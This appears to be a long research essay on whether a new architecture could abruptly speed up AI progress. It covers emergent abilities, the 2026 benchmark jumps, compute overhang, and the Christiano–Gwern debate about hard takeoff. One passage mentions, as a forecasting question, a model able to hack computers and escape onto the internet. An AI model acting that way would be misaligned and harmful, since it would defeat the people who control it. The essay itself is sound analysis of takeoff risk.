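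Researchers were automating the search for architectures before language models could program. The Evolved Transformer of 2019 came from a program that mutated the original transformer and kept the best versions. In tests by Narang and colleagues, it ended with a slightly higher loss than the standard transformer (1.863 against 1.838) but used about a tenth less computation.

These results are all modest, and five-minute experiments are particularly unlikely to reveal a gain that appears only at large scale. Still, agents can try thousands of odd ideas that no person would have time for. They could also shorten the period in which a new design works but is still weak, which would leave rivals less time to catch up.

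### Rivals and hybrids in late 2026

The architecture of leading models has already changed considerably, one part at a time. Dubach reports that more than 60 percent of the frontier models released in 2025 use mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

Other changes affect attention. Linear attention and state space models, such as Mamba, summarize the earlier text in a fixed-size memory, as the LSTM did. This takes much less computation than ordinary attention on long texts but makes exact recall difficult, so hybrid models keep some layers of ordinary attention. AI21's Jamba has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and processes text about three times as fast as Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts transformer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one ordinary attention layer for every three linear ones.

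These hybrids mainly make models cheaper to run, especially on long texts. In a survey that Dubach cites, Fichtl and colleagues looked at the top ten models on every major benchmark and found that all of them still used the transformer.

A more radical redesign came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in August 2026. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which is thought to store much of the model's knowledge. Each layer can use only its own store. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) describes a model whose layers all share one large store, so a late layer can use information that a transformer would have stored in an early one.

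The laboratory trained a Mobius model and a transformer on the same amount of data. Each had 7 billion parameters, of which it used about 1 billion at a time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mobius matched the transformer's final score after seeing 62.6 percent of the data. If compute fell by the same proportion, the gain would be 1.6-fold, or about 11 months of progress at the 16-month doubling time. The compute saving may be smaller, because the shared store puts more strain on memory and makes each pass through the network less efficient. The result also comes from only one pair of models and one benchmark.

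The team then converted an existing model, Qwen3.5-35B, to the new architecture and continued training it on about a trillion tokens. Its average score on nine general benchmarks rose from 65.1 to 67.9, and it answered questions nearly four times as fast, mostly because its answers were shorter. On one algebra question, it used 516 tokens, compared with 2,364 for the original. However, the original had not received the additional training, so the training may account for some of the improvement.

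Some new companies are trying to replace the transformer entirely. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, the chief executive of one such company, Pathway. Pathway wants models to learn continually from experience and to reason without putting every step into words, and Stamirowska considers transformers badly suited to both. The Pathway model they discussed has 150 million parameters, fewer than the transformer Narang and colleagues used in 2021, so it isn't yet evidence of how the design would behave at the scale of the leading models.

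Investors have put far more money into Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. They valued it at $32 billion when it had about 20 employees and no revenue. Dubach interprets this as a bet that the next leap requires a new architecture.

### Exhausted or merely rare

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told students at TreeHacks, a Stanford University hackathon, on February 14, 2026, "I bet there is another new architecture to find." He predicted that it would be as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM, and said that AI models were now smart enough to help find it.

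Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as an admission that current methods won't lead to AGI. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. Altman also told the students that anyone then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). At another Stanford appearance, covered in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called it "quite misguided" to bet against the scaling of language models. He seems to expect a new architecture to add to the progress that scaling will bring anyway, and he gave no evidence that one exists.

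Mixture-of-experts designs may be one large architectural gain since 2017, judging by the studies that Forethought cites. But they arrived gradually rather than as a jump, as we would expect on the gradual view. Researchers were already combining them with LSTMs before the transformer appeared, and most frontier models had adopted them by 2025.

If mixture-of-experts designs don't count, nine years have passed without a discovery on the transformer's scale. This is only weak evidence that none remain. If such discoveries came at random, once a decade on average, there would be a 41 percent chance of nine years without one. If they came every three years on average, the chance would be only 5 percent, so the record is stronger evidence against frequent large discoveries. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that none remained and a 50 percent chance that they came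 once a decade should now be about 71 percent confident that none remain.

That calculation gives every year equal weight, though the field has grown enormously. If researchers did as much searching in the last nine years as they would have done in 30 years at the 2017 level, the chance of finding nothing would fall to 5 percent, and confidence that none remain should rise to about 95 percent. But much of that searching went into improving the transformer. All of Barnett's 36 innovations come from models built on it. If the effort spent on very different designs stayed near its 2017 level, 71 percent is still the better estimate for those designs.

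Byrnes thinks researchers quickly get close to the limits of a given approach, but he still expects a different kind of AI to bring a sudden leap.

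## How a small gain in loss can produce a large gain in ability

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer lowered language models' loss by only 5.4 percent. Even a reduction that small can greatly improve a model's abilities, because loss is an average over every word of a text, and many useful tasks require a long run of correct decisions. A model that makes slightly fewer errors can go from almost always failing such a task to usually completing it. The level of underlying performance at which this happens is called a capability threshold.

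### A task with 50 steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that makes an error on 5 percent of steps completes the task with a probability of 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If its error rate falls to 1 percent, the probability is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. Where the steep rise comes depends on the length of the task:

| Errors per step | Success, 5 steps | Success, 50 steps | Success, 500 steps |
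|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% | 0% |
| 2% | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

As the error rate falls, this model's score on 5-step tasks improves slowly from fair to excellent, while its score on 500-step tasks stays near zero until the error rate is well below 1 percent. Cutting the error rate to a fifth, from 5 percent to 1 percent, makes the longest task that the model completes half the time about five times as long, from about 14 steps to 69.

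The effect on loss can be tiny. If each step is the choice of a single word, a model that gives the right word a probability of 95 percent has a loss of 0.051 on that word. At 99 percent the loss is 0.010. If one word in ten of ordinary text is a choice of this kind, the improvement lowers the average loss by about 0.004, which is 0.2 percent for a model with a total loss of 2.0. A model can also lower its loss by much more than this without gaining any ability that people want, for instance by predicting names in news articles slightly better.

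Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly, because an agent (a model that works through a task on its own using tools) can often notice and fix its mistakes. If it makes errors on 5 percent of steps but repairs four out of five in time, only 1 percent of steps are fatal, and its success rate rises from 8 to 61 percent even though it makes errors just as often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that AI could complete longer tasks mainly because it had become more reliable and better at adapting to its mistakes.

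Some steps are also much harder than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. If every step had carried the same small risk of failure, the agent would have succeeded about half the time on each task. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some failures therefore seem to come from something specific the model can't do, and a lower error rate elsewhere wouldn't fix them. The formula explains why thresholds exist, but it can't be used to find the threshold for a given task.

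### Gwern's objection to smooth curves

In 2021, Matthew Barnett's smooth chart of Penn Treebank scores started an argument about whether we can learn anything about a model's abilities from its falling loss. Gwern thought the chart was precise but addressed the wrong question. Researchers often express loss in bits per character, and he saw nothing in a score of 0.80 to explain why a model at that level was useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.95 was a toy.

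He imagined questioning a forecaster who has only the chart. The forecaster can say how far the line will have fallen by a given date, but can't say at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve Winograd schemas (a test of common sense that asks what a pronoun refers to), or which ability will appear next.

Gwern also explained how the loss curve could be smooth while abilities jumped. He believed the curve averages hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs. If a thousand skills each account for a thousandth of the possible improvement, a model that suddenly masters one of them moves the curve by 0.1 percent of that improvement.

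Yudkowsky said this was partly why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He cared about questions like Gwern's, and didn't know what it would mean to be a gradualist about them when nobody knew how they related to the smooth trends. He compared this to asking when people would land on the moon and being told that human brain size had followed a smooth trend for a million years. He granted that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could say where on the curve each ability appears.

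Barnett replied that researchers study how perplexity relates to particular tasks. In a paper on a Google chatbot, for example, perplexity had a highly linear relationship with human ratings of how sensible and specific the chatbot's answers were. He accepted that a few abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might jump, but he expected far more to improve steadily. He was also a little suspicious that the abilities said to jump were the hard-to-measure ones. He said opponents who expected jumps could choose a measurable ability and bet on it.

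Christiano made a similar offer. He was happy to forecast benchmark scores, which jobs AI does, and how much people pay for that work. Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones, and Christiano was skeptical of positions whose defenders couldn't propose any. He also said that people who work on large models usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about rather than perplexity.

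The 50-step task helps explain why both sides had good examples. Human raters judged the chatbot's answers one at a time, so a chatbot with fewer bad answers got a proportionally better score. But a sum is wrong if any digit is wrong. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-3 answered 80 percent of three-digit addition problems correctly. The next-largest version, with about a thirteenth of the parameters, got fewer than 10 percent right.

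Another participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that even this jump would probably look smooth if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. Developers don't do that, because each large model is expensive. One big step in scale can therefore take an ability from nearly absent to fairly reliable, without anyone seeing a weaker version that might have served as a warning.

Gwern had the stronger argument about specific abilities. He asked for a forecast from 2018 of what models of a given size would be able to do. Barnett had none, and replied that he had only meant that GPT-3's measured performance was predictable. Predicting measured performance is a real achievement for the gradual view, but it leaves out most of what people want to know about what a model will be able to do.

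### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases like GPT-3's arithmetic in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. They plotted several model families' scores against training compute. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better. They also noticed that on some tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved with scale even among small models whose scores were flat.

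In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jump comes from a scoring rule that hides steady improvement. If a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L symbols right with probability p^L, the same formula as for the 50-step task. When they instead counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. Larger test sets also showed that the small models sometimes succeeded, but too rarely for the original tests to detect.

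Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the model's text exactly matches the correct answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

These results give forecasters a good reason to measure partial success, which can provide early warning of an ability. The jumps still matter, though. The all-or-nothing score is the accurate one for someone who needs a working program, because a program that is 95 percent correct may not run.

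In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found thresholds that the scoring rule could not explain. They trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 sets of test questions, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed. On MMLU and grade-school math problems, scores stayed near guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The pattern remained when the researchers gave partial credit.

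The figure of 2.2 applies only to the study's data and tokenizer. But if loss largely determines ability, a new architecture that lowers loss should unlock the same abilities that more compute would have unlocked later. This may not hold for very different designs, since all the models in the study were transformers. For example, LSTMs struggle mainly with the later words of a passage, so an LSTM and a transformer with equal average loss would probably have different strengths. An architecture that was unusually good at one kind of step could cross some thresholds earlier than we would expect from its loss.

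### Predicting scores from loss

Researchers have since tried to answer Gwern by predicting scores in two stages, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a series of small models with 1 percent of the compute used for the large ones. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points of the large models' accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks.

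In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined published results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39 percent of them. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. These results suggest that Barnett was too optimistic in expecting most abilities to follow loss closely, though many of the remaining tasks had noisy or irregular trends rather than sudden jumps.

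Even on a smooth measure of ability, some increases can be much easier than others of the same size. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with length, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement could raise a model's time horizon from about 2 minutes to about 30.

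*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in real capability, or the reverse. If that is right, a jump on a benchmark is weak evidence of an equally large jump in what AI can do.

### The benchmark runs of 2026

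Two difficult benchmarks recently went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in a short time. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. Later scores depended heavily on the software around the model:

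| Month in 2026 | Model | Basic setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the August result, in which the adapted setup was an agent system from Nvidia. For the September scores, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra played better with the adapted setup and cost about $19,000 to run instead of $26,000.

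OpenAI had already demonstrated the effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the results of turning on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first of six levels with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the two features on. OpenAI had not changed the model's architecture or retrained it, so its loss was the same as before.

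Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard setup at maximum reasoning effort, six months after the best models had scored under 1 percent. Most of that gain presumably came from better models, but reasoning time mattered too. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6 percent with the same setup. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits Astra's near-perfect result to a different setup, which is fair for the last 37 points.

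The other benchmark, Tier 4 of FrontierMath, contains research-level mathematics problems commissioned by Epoch AI. When the benchmark launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Epoch AI revised the problem set between the two results, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the revision can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 90 points.

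Games that punish mistakes show the same pattern. In *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, a player makes a long series of decisions, and a few bad ones can end the run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty.

### Whether broader measures jumped too

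A jump in AI ability as a whole should show up in indices that combine many tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The index therefore rose by 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5 and by 16 points in the 13 months after it. That is a slightly slower rise, even though FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved during the second period.

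Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by only 4 points, or about three months of progress at that pace. Small differences on the index are also uncertain, since Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in one analysis and 166 in another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 61 points on its own general intelligence index, although Astra did better on coding and used far fewer tokens.

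METR's time horizons have grown quickly but fairly steadily. They doubled about every seven months from 2019, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the more recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent across different ways of treating the human completion times, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

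METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. METR could still have missed a jump, because its earlier tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

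The broad measures show one clear break, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted later results on four measures. On three of them, including the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

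Epoch AI links this break to more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), more computation while answering, and written reasoning. None of these requires a new architecture. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts allowed and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

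A later speedup is harder to explain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on its own capability index rising nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. That would make size a major cause, but METR could publish very little of the underlying data, so outsiders can't say much about whether it was.

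No known change of architecture explains the 2026 benchmark scores. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The company could have changed the architecture without saying so, and Marcus (2026) complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how the system works. But the improvements that the developers do describe are enough to show that models can master a benchmark within months without a new architecture.

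Models still seem to fall short of the thresholds for most practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organization expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark estimates of the length of tasks models can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ in many ways, so the ratios are rough, but they suggest that large gains on benchmarks can leave messy, long-running work mostly out of reach.

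### What a new architecture would add

Any source of progress can push a model over a threshold. In the 50-step example, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete, so METR's original doubling time means that the error rate halves every seven months. If the error rate starts at 5 percent, ordinary progress raises the success rate from 8 percent to 28 percent after seven months and 53 percent after fourteen.

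A new architecture could deliver those fourteen months of progress in a single release. If effective compute doubles every three months, as Ho and colleagues' estimates imply, the architecture would need to provide a compute-equivalent gain of about 25 times. The success rate would rise from 8 to 53 percent, but on a 500-step task it would still be 0.2 percent. At the faster pace of early 2026, ordinary progress would produce the same improvement in about seven months.

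The ability would appear quickly in either case, but with the new architecture it would appear sooner, and nobody would have had a model with a 28 percent success rate to study first.

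## How quickly a new architecture could use existing compute

How much a new architecture improves the first model that uses it depends partly on how much computing power its developers can give it. A compute overhang is existing computing power that a better method could use immediately. The transformer's advantage grew along with training budgets after 2017, so it became part of the general trend in AI capability. With a large overhang, much of a new architecture's advantage could appear in a single model.

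### From eight chips to a million

Google researchers trained the large version of the first transformer in three and a half days, on one machine with eight chips. Later models used vastly more compute:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| First transformer, large version | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Probably 10^21 to 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
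| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 |

The GPT-2 figure is a rough estimate. Epoch AI says only that the model used less than 10^23 FLOP. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2, took 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train.

GPT-3 used almost 14,000 times as much training compute as the first transformer, which came three years earlier. If Gundlach and colleagues' measurements extrapolate to that scale, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have been about 40 to 50 times larger with GPT-3's training compute than with the first transformer's.

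A shortage of chips only partly explains the wait. In 2017 DeepMind, which has the same owner as Google, trained AlphaGo Zero with more than 10^23 FLOP, over 4,000 times what the first transformer used. So there was already some compute overhang, but hardly anyone had reason to think that using it to train a language model would be worthwhile. Developers now expect larger runs to be worthwhile, and they have far more chips.

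Those chips are usually counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, Colossus 2 could repeat the training of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, in under ten days.

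Today's overhang consists mainly of chips that a developer could take away from other work. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Christiano's condition

In his 2021 exchange with Gwern about LSTMs, Christiano described a case in which he would expect a new architecture to cause a hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt leap to vastly more powerful AI. Existing methods would have to stop benefiting from extra compute at, say, 10^25 FLOP, while AGI researchers had 10^30. The new method would also have to bring a speedup of more than tenfold.

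Under those conditions, a developer could immediately make good use of 100,000 times more compute than before. Training compute currently grows about fivefold a year, so that increase equals about seven years of growth, not counting the speedup.

Christiano did not consider the transformer an example of this. He argued that if LSTMs stall at the scale researchers are already using, a replacement has little unused compute to use. He also thinks fields tend to become smoother and more efficient as they grow, although the potential benefit of an idea that improves scaling also grows. Gwern replied that the transformer was a clean break from recurrent networks, and that the overhang would have kept growing until someone discovered the transformer.

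Christiano considered another route to a hard takeoff. If AGI researchers use only a small part of the world's compute, a modest improvement could set off a very rapid increase in spending. He doubted this would happen because AI budgets had grown quickly from a tiny base, and he expected most of the feasible growth to be over by the time AI became transformative. That growth is not over yet. Epoch AI finds that others still use a lot of AI compute outside the top labs, though it says those labs may capture a much larger share within a few years.

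Nobody has close to 10^30 FLOP available today. Running at 40 percent of theoretical speed, all the chips that the five developers in Epoch AI's estimate had at the end of 2025 would need about 13 years to perform that many operations. But the size of the gap matters more than the absolute numbers, and a smaller gap could open fairly easily.

Companies could keep multiplying their compute for seven years after their methods had stopped benefiting from it, because they also buy chips to serve users, run experiments and do reinforcement learning. They would be unlikely to do so if they used chips only for training. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Yet in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the company's published figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,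 released almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to the shift to reasoning models and to post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant).

Anthropic's training runs are also small compared with its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days and 4 × 10^27 in a hundred days.

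That suggests an overhang of one or two orders of magnitude, far short of Christiano's five. Some of the benefit would also be available without a new architecture, because a developer could use the same chips to train a larger transformer. The overhang adds to an architectural jump only to the extent that the old design would have wasted the extra compute or made a larger model too expensive to be worth training.

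### Starting where the old method stopped

Writing on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander gave a 25 percent chance that someone will find a new paradigm as important as the transformer within three years. He claimed that a new paradigm won't need another five years of scaling up, and that any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of the human brain.

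His second claim is that the new paradigm will most likely start wherever language models stop working, and continue at the same rate. He reasons that labs won't risk switching while the old method still turns compute into results. If that method stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try proposals they already have, after which progress would resume.

The first claim makes the second less certain. If training budgets keep growing fivefold a year during a stall, a replacement found after three months could be trained with 1.5 times as much compute as the old method had when it stopped improving. One found after two years could use 25 times as much, and would start well above the level where the old method stopped. Alexander's smooth handover therefore depends on a good replacement being nearly ready when the stall begins. A hybrid that several labs have already tested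 probably would be, but a design that looks bad in small experiments may not be.

His account also leaves out the possibility that a lab finds a much better design while transformers are still improving. The lab would then have a good reason to switch early, and the size of the jump would depend on how much better the new design was.

### Converting a gain into years

The formula for converting a compute-equivalent gain into years of progress is

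years = log(gain) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold each year and better software makes each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 12.3-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain equals about 1.8 years of progress (log 100 / log 12.3 = 2 / 1.09).

The same gain equals almost nine years of algorithmic progress at a 16-month doubling time. That comparison counts only better methods, but the performance trend also includes growth in compute, so effective compute is the better standard for judging whether a new model would stand out from the trend.

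| Yearly growth: compute × software | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 × 3 = 12.3 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 4.1 × 10 = 41 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 × 3 = 15 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 × 10 = 50 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 × 1 = 5 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |

The 4.1-fold rate is an older estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, which changes the results little. The software rate is much less certain. Ho and colleagues estimate about threefold a year, while Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Across that interval, a hundredfold gain equals ten months to two years of progress.

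The smallest jump that AI Impacts calls moderate is worth ten years of progress. At a rate of fifteenfold a year, that would require a gain of almost 600 billion times.

The rate of software progress may also include gains that appear only because compute budgets grow. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold improvement each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, even though their algorithms don't look that different. It attributes much of the efficiency gap to better data and gains that depend on scale.

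This affects the conversion because the gain and the growth rate need the same baseline. A lab would naturally compare a new architecture with a current transformer. If part of the threefold software rate comes from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, that part doesn't help a current transformer catch up with the new design. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where all the measured software progress is of this kind and a hundredfold gain equals almost three years instead of less than two.

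### Whether the trend itself is changing

Growth in training compute may soon slow. Part of that growth has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the leading models to reach that limit around 2027. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is also growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year compared with about sixfold in 2023. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year and software kept improving threefold a year, an invention that brought a hundredfold gain would equal 2.3 years of progress, more than it would at the current pace.

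The leading labs' compute spending is currently growing faster than chip sales. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Software progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

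Shulman said a kink like this would count against the gradual view, but only if a single huge discovery caused it. The loss figures alone can't show whether the cause was a new architecture, better data, larger runs or several smaller improvements. The measurement is also uncertain. Mowshowitz reports concerns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports concerns that the shape of the curve may be an artifact, though he doubts this. Radar Digital adds that capability did not speed up by the same amount on broader measures.

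In comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training compute, guesses that new training methods in 2026 gave about a threefold gain in effective compute. At the table's rate of fifteenfold a year, that equals about five months of progress. If the trend has become steeper, a given architectural gain equals less time than the table indicates.

### From a promising result to a finished model

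Even a developer with a million chips can't move straight from a small experiment to a leading product. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers therefore test a design at progressively larger sizes. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that labs want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long, expensive training run.

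These trials take little computing time. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about three days, and 100,000 can perform 10^25 in the same time. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 such runs a month in December 2025. Most of the delay would come from interpreting the results and fixing what goes wrong.

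Researchers also have to retune the design at each size, which makes each round of trials take longer. Chen and colleagues found that using a transformer's settings can hide another design's advantage, so researchers who retune too little may abandon a good design.

Then engineers have to write efficient code for the chips. A large overhang makes this less urgent for the first big training run. If the chips ran at 10 percent of their theoretical speed instead of 40 percent, repeating Grok 4's training on Colossus 2 would take about 39 days instead of ten. A developer might well accept that delay, but it could hardly accept a fourfold increase in the cost of serving about a billion users.

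A final training run that uses the whole overhang could take months. Adding chips shortens a run of fixed size, but competition encourages developers to make the run bigger instead. A learning system that needed little compute would avoid most of this wait. Companies may also delay runs deliberately. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has postponed a large run until January 2027, and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

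Post-training comes next, and it can matter as much as the underlying model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems through reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The first model with a new architecture could therefore have a record-low pretraining loss and still seem worse than a well-trained transformer.

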